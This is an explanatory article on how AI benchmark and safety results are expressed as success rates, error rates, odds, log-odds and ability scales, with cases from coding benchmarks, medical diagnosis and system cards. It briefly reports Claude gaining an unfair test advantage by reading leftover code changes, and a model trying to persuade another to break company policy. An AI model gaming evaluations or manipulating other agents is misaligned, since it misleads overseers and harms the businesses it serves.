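# Success Rates and Error Rates in Reports of AI Capability and Safety

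## Success rates, error rates and odds: the basic quantities

A success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and an error rate is the share that fail, so the two add up to 100%. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish success rates when they release a new model, and researchers use them to track progress between models. Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on such results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The same results can be reported as error rates, odds or a count of nines, and the choice affects how large an improvement or a danger looks.

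### Benchmarks, tasks and trials

Most published success rates come from a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks that different systems attempt under the same scoring rules. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, software problems or work in a simulated office. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a stated condition for success, and a trial is one attempt at it. These two definitions follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union use nearly the same definitions in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), but call a task a "test item". The meaning of "evaluation" is less settled. The network uses it for a set of tasks, while many people call that set a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing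 as a whole.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 programming tasks, is a typical case. In each task, the AI system receives a report of a problem in a real software project, along with the project's code, and has to change the code to fix the problem. The system is usually an agent, meaning a language model (a program that produces text) running in a loop with tools such as a file editor, so that it can act, look at the result and act again. The project's automated tests are then run. The trial is a success if the tests that failed before now pass and the change has broken nothing else. Any other result is a failure, even if the change fixes most of the problem.

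The grader is the program, person or second AI model that decides the result. Some graders give partial credit instead of a pass or fail. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional work in business software, awards points for parts of a task, and one run earned 19 of 28 points, a score of 0.679. Turning such scores into a success rate requires choosing a passing score, and the rate depends on that choice. A grader can also miss what matters to the user. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task even though it found a loophole in the booking policy and reached a better solution for the customer than the task's designers had foreseen.

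### Rates, changes, odds and nines

A system that attempts 500 tasks once each and passes 450 has a success rate of 90% and an error rate of 10%. When testers run several trials per task, they work out the success rate on each task and then average those rates.

A change in a rate can be stated as a difference in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting rate, and the two are easy to confuse. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of a success rate that rises from 31% to 33%. This is a rise of two percentage points, or a relative increase of about 6.5% (2/31). The error rate falls from 69% to 67%, a relative reduction of about 2.9% (2/69). All of these figures are correct, so a claim that a system is "6% better" means little unless the reader knows what the 6% is a percentage of.

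The odds of success are the success rate divided by the error rate. A system with a 90% success rate has odds of 9, or nine successes for every failure. At 50% the odds are 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(success rate ÷ error rate)

Log-odds are zero at a success rate of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The scale is symmetrical, so 90% corresponds to +2.20 and 10% to −2.20. Doubling the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds, whatever the starting success rate.

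Engineers often describe very reliable systems by counting nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine means a tenth as many failures. The number of nines is the negative base-10 logarithm of the error rate, so 95% is about 1.3 nines.

The table applies these measures to four versions of an invented system, which will serve as a running example.

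| Version | Success rate | Error rate | Expected failures in 1,000 trials | Odds of success | Log-odds | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 100 | 9 | 2.20 | 1 |
| B | 95% | 5% | 50 | 19 | 2.94 | 1.3 |
| C | 99% | 1% | 10 | 99 | 4.60 | 2 |
| D | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 | 999 | 6.91 | 3 |

Every column is calculated from the success rate, so converting one measure into another adds no information about the system. The columns also don't show how many trials the rate is based on. Statisticians account for this with the standard error, which measures how far a result would typically fall from the true rate by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for pass/fail scores as √(success rate × error rate / number of tasks). For 450 passes on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard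 errors to either side, from about 87.4% to 92.6%. The formula assumes that the 500 results are independent.

### Independent trials

Two trials are independent when knowing the result of one does not change the probability of success in the other. The probabilities of their results then multiply. If version A has a 10% chance of failing each of two independent attempts at a task, it fails both with a probability of 10% × 10%, or 1%. Suppose instead that all of version A's failures come from a fault in the test computer that makes every trial crash on one day in ten. The success rate is still 90%, but two attempts on the same day both fail with a probability of 10%, ten times as high as when the trials are independent.

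Anthropic's guide mentions one such shared cause, memory limits on the test machine that make several trials fail together. Dependence can also raise scores. In some of the company's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left over from earlier trials. The guide recommends starting every trial from a clean environment.

Tasks can depend on one another too. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the 9,622 questions estimated the score about as precisely as a thousand independent ones would.

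Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent draws from the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. Ten answers to each of 500 questions give 5,000 results, but if a question is hard, all ten answers to it are more likely to be wrong.

### Variation between tasks and between trials

A system with a 90% success rate might pass the same nine tasks in ten every time and always fail the rest, or it might have a 90% chance of passing any task on each attempt. If the failures are fixed, retrying a failed task is useless, but users can learn which tasks to keep away from the system. A second attempt usually works when failures are random, but any task can fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy does not distinguish between these cases, so they separately measure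 outcome consistency, the extent to which repeated trials of the same task end the same way.

Variance, a standard measure of spread, makes the distinction exact. For a single trial at a randomly chosen task:

total variance = variance of the success rate between tasks + average variance between trials at the same task

The total variance of a pass/fail score is the success rate times the error rate, which for version A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. All of this variance is between tasks if the same tenth of the tasks always fails, and between repeated trials of the same task if every task has a 90% chance of success.

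The split of variance between tasks and trials determines how much repeated trials can help. Miller works through a benchmark whose tasks have success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that a third of the variance lies between tasks and two thirds between trials. Running each task twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and running it six times cuts it by five ninths. Repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from differences in difficulty between tasks and can be reduced only by adding tasks.

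Whether differences between tasks add to the uncertainty depends on what the tester wants to know. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so only the model's answers vary by chance. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the testers could equally well have picked other questions. NIST also gives a real example of two equal averages with different patterns of variation. A group of language models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, but their accuracy varied more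 from question to question.

Success rates vary enough between identical runs to affect published comparisons. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, agent software and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials. Each combination's highest and lowest success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, although nothing was changed between runs. One agent averaged 31.4%, with single runs ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. A reported rise from 31% to 33% could therefore be due to chance. Results varied even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word, because small differences in how computers round and group their calculations led to different outputs.

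Scores on individual tasks can also vary much more between runs than an average over 500 tasks. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench*, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. *SaaS-Bench* interprets the Doubao result as a sign of a fixed failure. This is plausible, but three runs are weak evidence, because a model with a 70% chance of a low score on each run would get three in a row about a third of the time.

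In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks. They varied the instructions, model and time limit (five to twenty minutes), and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, some of the five runs finished and others did not. That share ranged from 18% on a set of astronomy questions to 72% on predicting how RNA molecules fold. The researchers conclude that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, also supports repeated runs, with broader evidence. Wang finds that when two models answer the same questions, variation between repeated answers usually adds more uncertainty to the difference in their scores than the choice of questions does.

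### Whose success counts

In much safety testing, a "success" is the bad outcome. Testers who try to make a system break its rules report an attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged to have drawn out undesirable behaviour. Suppose version C faces 1,000 attacks and resists 990. Its developer can report a 99% success rate in resisting attacks, and the testers can report a 1% attack success rate. The log-odds are +4.60 for resisting an attack and −4.60 for the attack succeeding.

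The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evaluations that check whether a model has particularly dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. If the four versions in the table were successive models in such a test, the rise from 90% to 99.9% would mean a growing hazard. But a low score would not rule out the hazard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that testers can underestimate a model when they fail to draw out abilities that it does not show under default settings. A model may also score low because it refuses the task. Readers need to know what a test counts as success, because the same refusal to write attack code is a failure in a test of hacking skill and a success in a test of safeguards.

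The right statistic depends on what the reader needs to know. Someone who can check several drafts and keep the best one needs to know the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k). Someone whose customers expect the same service every day needs the chance that all k attempts succeed (pass^k). The writer of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, may have to show that one kind of failure almost never happens. The network advises matching the statistic to the purpose, for instance using an average for typical performance and a worst-case figure for risk.

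## The same result reported as success and as error

### Relative and absolute change

When a new version of a system raises the success rate on a test from 98% to 99%, its successes in 1,000 trials go from 980 to 990, an increase of about 1%. Its failures halve, from 20 to 10. If the rate instead rises from 10% to 20%, successes double from 100 to 200, while failures drop from 900 to 800, a reduction of only a ninth.

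The success rate and the error rate always move by the same number of percentage points (the absolute change) in opposite directions, but their relative changes differ because they start from different places. The relative error reduction is:

relative error reduction = (earlier error rate − later error rate) ÷ earlier error rate

The relative gain in successes divides the same number of points by the earlier success rate. It follows that:

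relative error reduction = relative gain in successes × earlier odds of success

At a success rate of 98%, the odds are 49, so a relative increase of about 1.02% in successes cuts errors by 50%. At 10%, the odds are one ninth, so doubling successes cuts errors by 11%. The two percentages are equal only when the starting rate is 50%.

| Change in success rate | Percentage points | Gain in successes | Reduction in errors | Extra successes per 1,000 trials |
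|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 100% | 11% | 100 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 20% | 20% | 100 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 5.6% | 50% | 50 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.0% | 50% | 10 |
| 99.8% to 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 50% | 1 |

A writer can make any of these changes look large or small without saying anything false. They can say that the system that went from 98% to 99% "halved its errors" or "improved by one point", and that the one that went from 10% to 20% "doubled its score" or "still fails four times in five". Which system improved more depends on whether we compare relative changes in success rate or in error rate.

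The percentage change also depends on which system is the baseline. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, the new version makes 50% fewer errors than the old one, and the old version makes 100% more errors than the new one. Because a reduction can't exceed 100% but an increase can, a writer who wants a big number can report how much worse the weaker system is.

Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, describes a real case from the low end of the scale. Researchers gave leading language models ten hours and one graphics processor to train small models to do better on a set of benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 got the best result, raising the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Kirgis calls this a threefold improvement, which is correct for the success rate. The error rate fell by 17%, from 92.5% to 76.8%. Google and Alibaba, which made the small models, had reached 51.1% with their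 own training. Claude's score was "roughly half" of theirs, and its gain was 36% of the gain needed to match them.

The same arithmetic applies to declines. Kirgis cites OpenAI's figures on how well GPT-5.4 finds specific passages in long texts. Accuracy was 97.3% on short texts and 36.6% on the longest. In the longest texts, the model therefore found 62% fewer of the passages, and its error rate was 23 times as high.

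### Conventions in different fields

Speech recognition researchers report errors. Their standard measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

A transcript of a 100-word passage with three wrong words, one missing and one extra has a word error rate of 5%. Extra words can push the rate above 100%, so subtracting it from 100% does not always give a meaningful success rate. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured a word error rate of 5.9% for professional transcribers of telephone calls and reported that Microsoft's system did about as well.

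The ImageNet image recognition competition also ranked programs by their errors. Each program could make five guesses at the main object in a photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported a winning top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, or 42% fewer errors. As success rates, the same results are 84.7% and 73.8%, which means the winner recognised 15% more photographs.

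Weather forecasters mostly measure how far a forecast misses, such as the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions. Such an error has no matching success rate until someone chooses a tolerance, for example "within 100 kilometres". Forecasters also use skill scores, which compare a forecast with a simple reference, such as the average weather for that date:

skill score = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the reference)

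A skill score is a relative error reduction. A score of 0.4 means the forecast's error is 40% smaller than the reference forecast's, so the same forecast scores higher against a weaker reference.

Benchmarks for language models and agents usually report success rates, probably in part because early models failed most of the tasks, and a success rate shows progress more clearly when scores are low. Models now succeed at most tasks on many of these benchmarks. By March 2026, according to Kirgis, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached nearly 100% on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Researchers still plot such scores as success rates, so the last improvements on a nearly solved benchmark appear as an almost flat line.

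False statements by language models, or hallucinations, are an exception, because testers usually report them as an error rate. On AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a model may decline to answer, and the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 100 wrongly, and declines the other 300, has a hallucination rate of 100 out of 400, or 25%. A better-informed model that answers 800 correctly, gives the same number of wrong answers, and declines 100 has a rate of 100 out of 200, or 50%.

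Kirgis reports that more capable models tend to have higher hallucination rates on this benchmark. These models may guess more readily, which is what the measure is meant to capture. To tell whether their users receive more false answers, readers need the share of wrong answers among all responses.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosing patients. Microsoft AI announced the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In simulated cases, the system chose which questions to ask and which tests to order before settling on a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the researchers used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second group closer to what emergency departments usually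 see. For the hard cases, they reported physicians' scores with and without textbooks and online references.

| Cases and comparison group | AI correct | Physicians correct | Ratio of successes | AI wrong | Physicians wrong | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 17% | 64% | 73% |
| Hard cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 | 17% | 78% | 78% |
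| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 20% | 53% | 62% |

News reports quoted different rows. A Reuters story published by KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), said that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, a comparison with physicians who had references. In South Korea, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, led with a figure of up to 3.7 times, which comes from the comparison with physicians who had no references. The subheading applied that figure to both rare diseases and emergencies, although the article gives a ratio of about 1.7 for the emergency cases.

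King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that an earlier version of the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the same journal, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The system scored about the same in both years, so the multiple in the headlines fell from more than four to just over two mainly because the physicians in the newer comparison did better.

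Letting physicians use references raised their success rate from 22% to 36%, which cut the AI's advantage from 3.8 times their rate to 2.3 times. The ratio changed this much because the physicians' success rate was low. The AI's advantage in errors changed only from 78% fewer to 73% fewer. An opponent of the headline could fairly prefer to count errors, and so could a supporter, since physicians with references still made nearly four times as many errors as the AI.

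The percentage-point gap, 47 more correct diagnoses per 100 hard cases and 33 more per 100 typical ones, is the most useful figure for estimating how many patients might benefit. Typical cases are far more common in a hospital, so the smaller gap could affect more patients. The study cannot support such an estimate yet because, as EconoTimes notes, the cases were simulations, the comparison left out specialist teams, and the scores do not show whether patients would fare better.

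Microsoft also tested a cheaper configuration, which scored 81% on the hard cases. It solved 2% fewer cases than the 83% version, which is the same as making 12% more errors. On 304 cases, a score of 83% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so neither figure is strong evidence of a real difference without a case-by-case comparison of the two configurations.

### Safety figures from AI developers

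AI developers report both success rates and error rates in their safety announcements and in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Anthropic gave the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response, for which higher is better, and the share of harmless requests that the models refused, for which lower is better. To compare the two results, a reader first has to subtract one of them from 100%. If the harmless-response rate rises from 98% to 99%, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful response falls by half, from 2% to 1%.

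*Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI's release announcement from August 2025, reported relative reductions in errors. It described GPT-5's responses as about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's and, with extended reasoning, about 80% less likely than those of o3, an earlier reasoning model. The announcement also gave the underlying error rates, which were 11.6% for GPT-5 and 20.6% for GPT-4o, and 4.8% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 22.0% for o3.

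The size of the improvement also depended on whether errors were counted per claim or per response. The *GPT-5 System Card* reported that GPT-5's reasoning version had a 65% lower rate of errors per factual claim than o3, but 78% fewer responses with at least one major error. A long response contains many claims, and one major error counts against the whole response.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 91% of its updated model's responses complied with the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. The test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table converts this result and the two from the GPT-5 announcement from success rates to error rates, or vice versa.

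| Result as OpenAI published it | The same result in the other form |
|---|---|
| 91% of responses on suicide and self-harm complied, up from 77% | 9% fell short, down from 23%, a reduction of 61% |
| 11.6% of responses had a factual error, down from 20.6% | 88.4% had none, up from 79.4%, a gain of 11% |
| 4.8% of responses had a factual error, down from 22.0% | 95.2% had none, up from 78.0%, a gain of 22% |

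OpenAI also estimated that the update had cut the rate of non-compliant responses on this subject by 65% in actual use. It gave no starting rate, so readers can't convert the estimate into a share of acceptable responses. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%.

Any fall to zero is a 100% reduction, whether the earlier rate was 50% or 0.5% and whether the testers ran ten trials or ten thousand. In Kirgis's simulated customer service test, for example, one model tried to talk another into breaking company policy. Older models gave in easily, while the four newest never did. For attacks on a system, the rate also depends on the number of attempts allowed.

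Whether a relative change is calculated from the success rate or the failure rate matters most when the event is rare and harmful. If the share of successful attacks rises from 1% to 2%, the developer can report that resistance fell from 99% to 98%, a relative loss of about 1%. People dealing with the consequences will face twice as many successful attacks from the same number of attempts.

### How readers respond to each form

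Describing the same fact in positive or negative terms can change people's choices, which psychologists call a framing effect. *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982) reports the best-known medical experiment on this effect. Patients, physicians and business students chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many people out of 100 were alive after treatment, after one year and after five years, and others read how many had died. Surgery carried a 10% risk of death during treatment and radiation none, but surgery gave better odds of surviving five years. Of those who read the survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality figures. The physicians were about as susceptible to the framing as the patients.

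*How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information Before and After Consuming the Product* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988) found that people rated minced beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". The difference was smaller among people who tasted the meat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes another of Levin's experiments, in which people rated a medical treatment as more effective when its description gave a "50% success rate" rather than a "50% failure rate".

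Later evidence for the effect is weaker. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated a related experiment in 36 groups of participants, who chose between responses to an epidemic described by either lives saved or deaths. The effect was about half its original size. Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011), in the Cochrane review *Framing of Health Information Messages*, combined 11 comparisons of positive and negative wording and found little or no difference in how persuasive the messages were. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations, and the uncertainty allowed for a modest effect in either direction.

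The choice between relative and absolute figures has a clearer effect. A second Cochrane review from 2011, *Using Alternative Statistical Formats for Presenting Risks and Risk Reductions*, also by Akl and colleagues, covered 35 studies of patients, the public and health professionals. Readers rated a benefit 0.41 standard deviations larger and 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive when they saw the relative risk reduction instead of the absolute one. They did not understand the relative figures any better, but they understood natural frequencies, such as "2 in 100 people", better than percentages.

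Charts can have similar effects. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so a fall in errors from 20% to 10% looks as large as one from 2% to 1%. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, showed US residents the same death counts on a linear or a logarithmic chart. Of those who saw the linear chart, 84% answered a basic question about it correctly, compared with 41% for the logarithmic one. The scale also affected some of their attitudes, but Sevi and colleagues (2020) found no such effect on support for lockdowns in a Canadian experiment. Kirgis complains that charts of AI performance against cost often use logarithmic cost axes without labelling them, which hides how steeply costs have risen.

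Several experiments have used performance figures for AI or other automated systems. The most detailed is by Vicente and Matute, who asked 175 Spanish-speaking university students to imagine they were clinicians. The students classified tissue images as positive or negative for an invented disease, according to which of two cell colours was more common. A simulated AI made a recommendation for each of 60 images. One group read beforehand that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, a second read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure.

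The AI was wrong on ten of the 60 images, all with the same 40/60 mix of dark and light cells. On average, students misclassified 13% of these ten images if they had read "20% wrong", 20% if they had read "80% correct" and 29% if they had seen no figure. When the AI was right, the three groups did equally well. In a second round without the AI, the same groups misclassified an average of 7%, 13% and 19% of the images with that mix, respectively.

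These averages follow the order the researchers expected, but the evidence that the wording mattered is weak. The clear difference, in the second half of the AI-assisted round, was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure. The direct comparison between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was far from statistically significant. Judging from the spread of the students' scores, a reliable test of a seven-point difference would need roughly 300 people per group, and these two groups had 64 and 52. The direct comparison therefore doesn't support the abstract's conclusion that stressing errors worked better than stressing accuracy.

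On average, the students later overestimated the AI's error rate, which was 16.7%. Those who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%, those who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27%, and those given no figure came closest with 22%. Guesses also varied the most in the "80% correct" group. Some of its members may have had trouble converting a success rate into an error rate, although the experiment did not test this.

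Earlier results are mixed. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Lacson and colleagues in which people looked for a particular letter among others with the help of an automated aid. How much they used the aid depended on whether it was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song compared "80% accuracy" with "20% error rate" in a desert survival task and found no difference between the two. With either description, people trusted the AI less than when they received no figure.

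Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, tested wording without numbers. Thirty people each made 16 trips in a driving simulator. Before each trip, a screen described the automated driving system's chance of success or its chance of failure, for example "a relatively high chance of driving task success". The wording had no significant effect on trust or on how often people followed the system's advice. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.56 after the failure wording and 3.47 after the success wording. Trust varied much more with how often the system was right, averaging 4.05 when it was always right and 3.09 when it was right half the time.

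Experience may explain part of this pattern. Drivers who watch a system at work, like the people who tasted the beef, have better evidence than its label, but someone who reads a system card or a news report before deciding whether to allow a system has only the description. The experiments with AI figures used systems that failed often and described each system's performance at one point in time. They did not test the cases that matter most for safety reports, such as how people react to "99% safe" against "1% unsafe", or to "half as many errors" against "one percentage point better".

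*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study in which people matched faces with help from AI, notes that developers use accuracy rates as a selling point. It also notes that research on whether knowing the accuracy helps users has had mixed results.

### When each form is useful

The case for relative error reduction is strongest when the success rate is close to 100%. If a company's staff correct every failure by hand, a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% halves that work, even though success rates of 98% and 99% look nearly the same. Relative error reduction also accounts for how little room for improvement is left. A system at 98% can gain only two more points, so a measure based on points gained would make progress seem to stop just as the system was becoming dependable enough for more demanding uses.

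A comparison of error rates can rest on very few failures. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, going from 98% to 99% success means going from ten failures to five. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 percentage points, so the halving of errors could easily be due to chance. Some of the remaining failures may also come from faulty answer keys, which no improvement in the system can fix.

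Relative gains in success are more useful when success rates are low. A chemist who can quickly test a model's suggestions and discard the bad ones gets twice as many useful ideas when the success rate rises from 10% to 20%, a benefit that the 11% fall in errors barely reflects. The same is true of dangerous abilities. A model that completes 20% of simulated cyberattacks instead of 10% is a greater threat, even though it still fails most of the time.

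Readers need absolute rates to work out how many people a failure affects. Halving an error rate prevents 10,000 failures in a million uses if the rate was 2%, but only 100 if it was 0.02%. Even a small rate can affect many people when a system has many users. In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

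A report that gives both rates, the number of trials and what counts as a failure lets readers calculate all the other forms. "Failures fell from 10 in 500 trials to 5 in 500" takes only a few more words than "errors fell by half" and shows how small the counts are.

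## Log-odds and ability scales

Percentages are hard to compare near 0% and 100%, where a large change in reliability may move the success rate by less than a point. Log-odds spread these differences out. In the running example, version C succeeds 99% of the time and version D 99.9%, a gap of 0.9 percentage points or 2.31 units of log-odds. A rise from 50% to 50.9% is also 0.9 points, but only 0.04 units of log-odds.

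### One unit of log-odds

Adding one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, by e (about 2.72). At a success rate of 50%, this raises the odds from 1 to 2.72 and the success rate to 73%. At 99%, it raises the odds from 99 to 269 and the success rate to 99.63%.

| Starting success rate | After one more unit | Percentage points gained | Change in successes | Change in errors |
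|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.67% | 1.67 | +167% | −1.7% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 | +132% | −15% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | +46% | −46% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 | +6.7% | −61% |
| 99% | 99.63% | 0.63 | +0.6% | −63% |

Log-odds track relative gains in success when scores are low and relative reductions in error when scores are high. A one-unit increase in log-odds multiplies the success rate by about 2.7 near 0% and cuts the error rate by about 63% near 100%.

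Log-odds also have no ceiling, because the odds keep growing as the error rate shrinks toward zero. A system that starts at 50% and gains one unit of log-odds a year will score 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3% in the following five years. On a chart, its success rate levels off even though its log-odds rise in a straight line.

### Ability minus difficulty

A success rate describes a system and a set of tasks together. A score of 90% may come from a strong system on hard tasks or a weak one on easy tasks. The logistic model separates the two by giving each system an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale, and assuming that:

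log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

Raising e to the power of each side turns log-odds into odds:

success rate ÷ error rate = e^(ability − difficulty)

Solving for the success rate gives:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 88% of the time when its ability is two units above the difficulty, and 27% of the time when its ability is one unit below.

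Chess ratings work the same way, with an opponent's strength in place of a task's difficulty. Gregory Lewis notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the Elo formula for the chance of winning is the logistic model with different scaling. A lead of 100 Elo points, about 0.58 units of log-odds, gives a 64% chance of winning whether the players are beginners or grandmasters.

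Neither abilities nor difficulties are known in advance. Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams and intelligence tests, estimates both from the results. Suppose system P scores 73% on test X and 50% on test Y, while system Q scores 88% on test Y and 50% on test Z. Only differences matter in the model, so one value can be fixed freely. If test X has difficulty 0:

- P's ability is 1, because 73% is one unit of log-odds.
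- Y's difficulty is also 1, because P passes half of it.
- Q's ability is 3, because 88% puts it two units above Y.
- Z's difficulty is 3, because Q passes half of it.

Although the two systems share only test Y, the model now predicts that Q should score about 95% on X and P about 12% on Z, which nobody has measured. With more systems and tests, the results never fit together this neatly, so a computer searches for the values that come closest to reproducing them all.

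Most applications add a slope for each test, which psychologists call its discrimination. The log-odds of success then equal the slope times the gap between ability and difficulty. A system whose ability is one unit above the difficulty scores 62% on a test with a slope of 0.5 and 88% on a test with a slope of 2. The slope makes the model fit better, but, as Lewis explains, it also means that an extra unit of ability no longer adds the same log-odds on every test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fits a curve of this type for its time horizons, using the time a task takes a human expert as the measure of difficulty.

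### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch treats each benchmark as a single test with its own difficulty and slope. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues. According to Lewis, the index covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks. By comparison, an item bank for a human ability test may contain hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people.

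Some scores need adjusting before the fit, because a model that guesses can score above zero and a flawed benchmark may have a highest possible score below 100%. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a correction for both, which it applies to a benchmark called WeirdML V2:

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (highest possible score − guessing score)

On a test with five options per question and no flawed questions, guessing scores 20% on average, so a raw score of 60% becomes 50% after adjusting for guessing. Any raw score below the guessing level counts as zero.

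The index's zero point and unit size are conventions. GPT-5 once scored 2.7 on it, and Lewis notes that the same model now scores 150. In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* the next month that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. If the index's units are sound, this eight-point gap can be compared with other gaps on the index. But because the zero point is a convention, dividing 174 by 166 does not show that the newer model is 5% more capable, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

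### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which combines public and internal benchmarks, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on more than eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

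Such a figure is a ratio of two slopes. If an index rises by 10 points a year before a certain date and by 19 points a year after it, progress is 1.9 times as fast after that date. The confidence interval covers chance variation under one method of analysis. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 using other reasonable methods.

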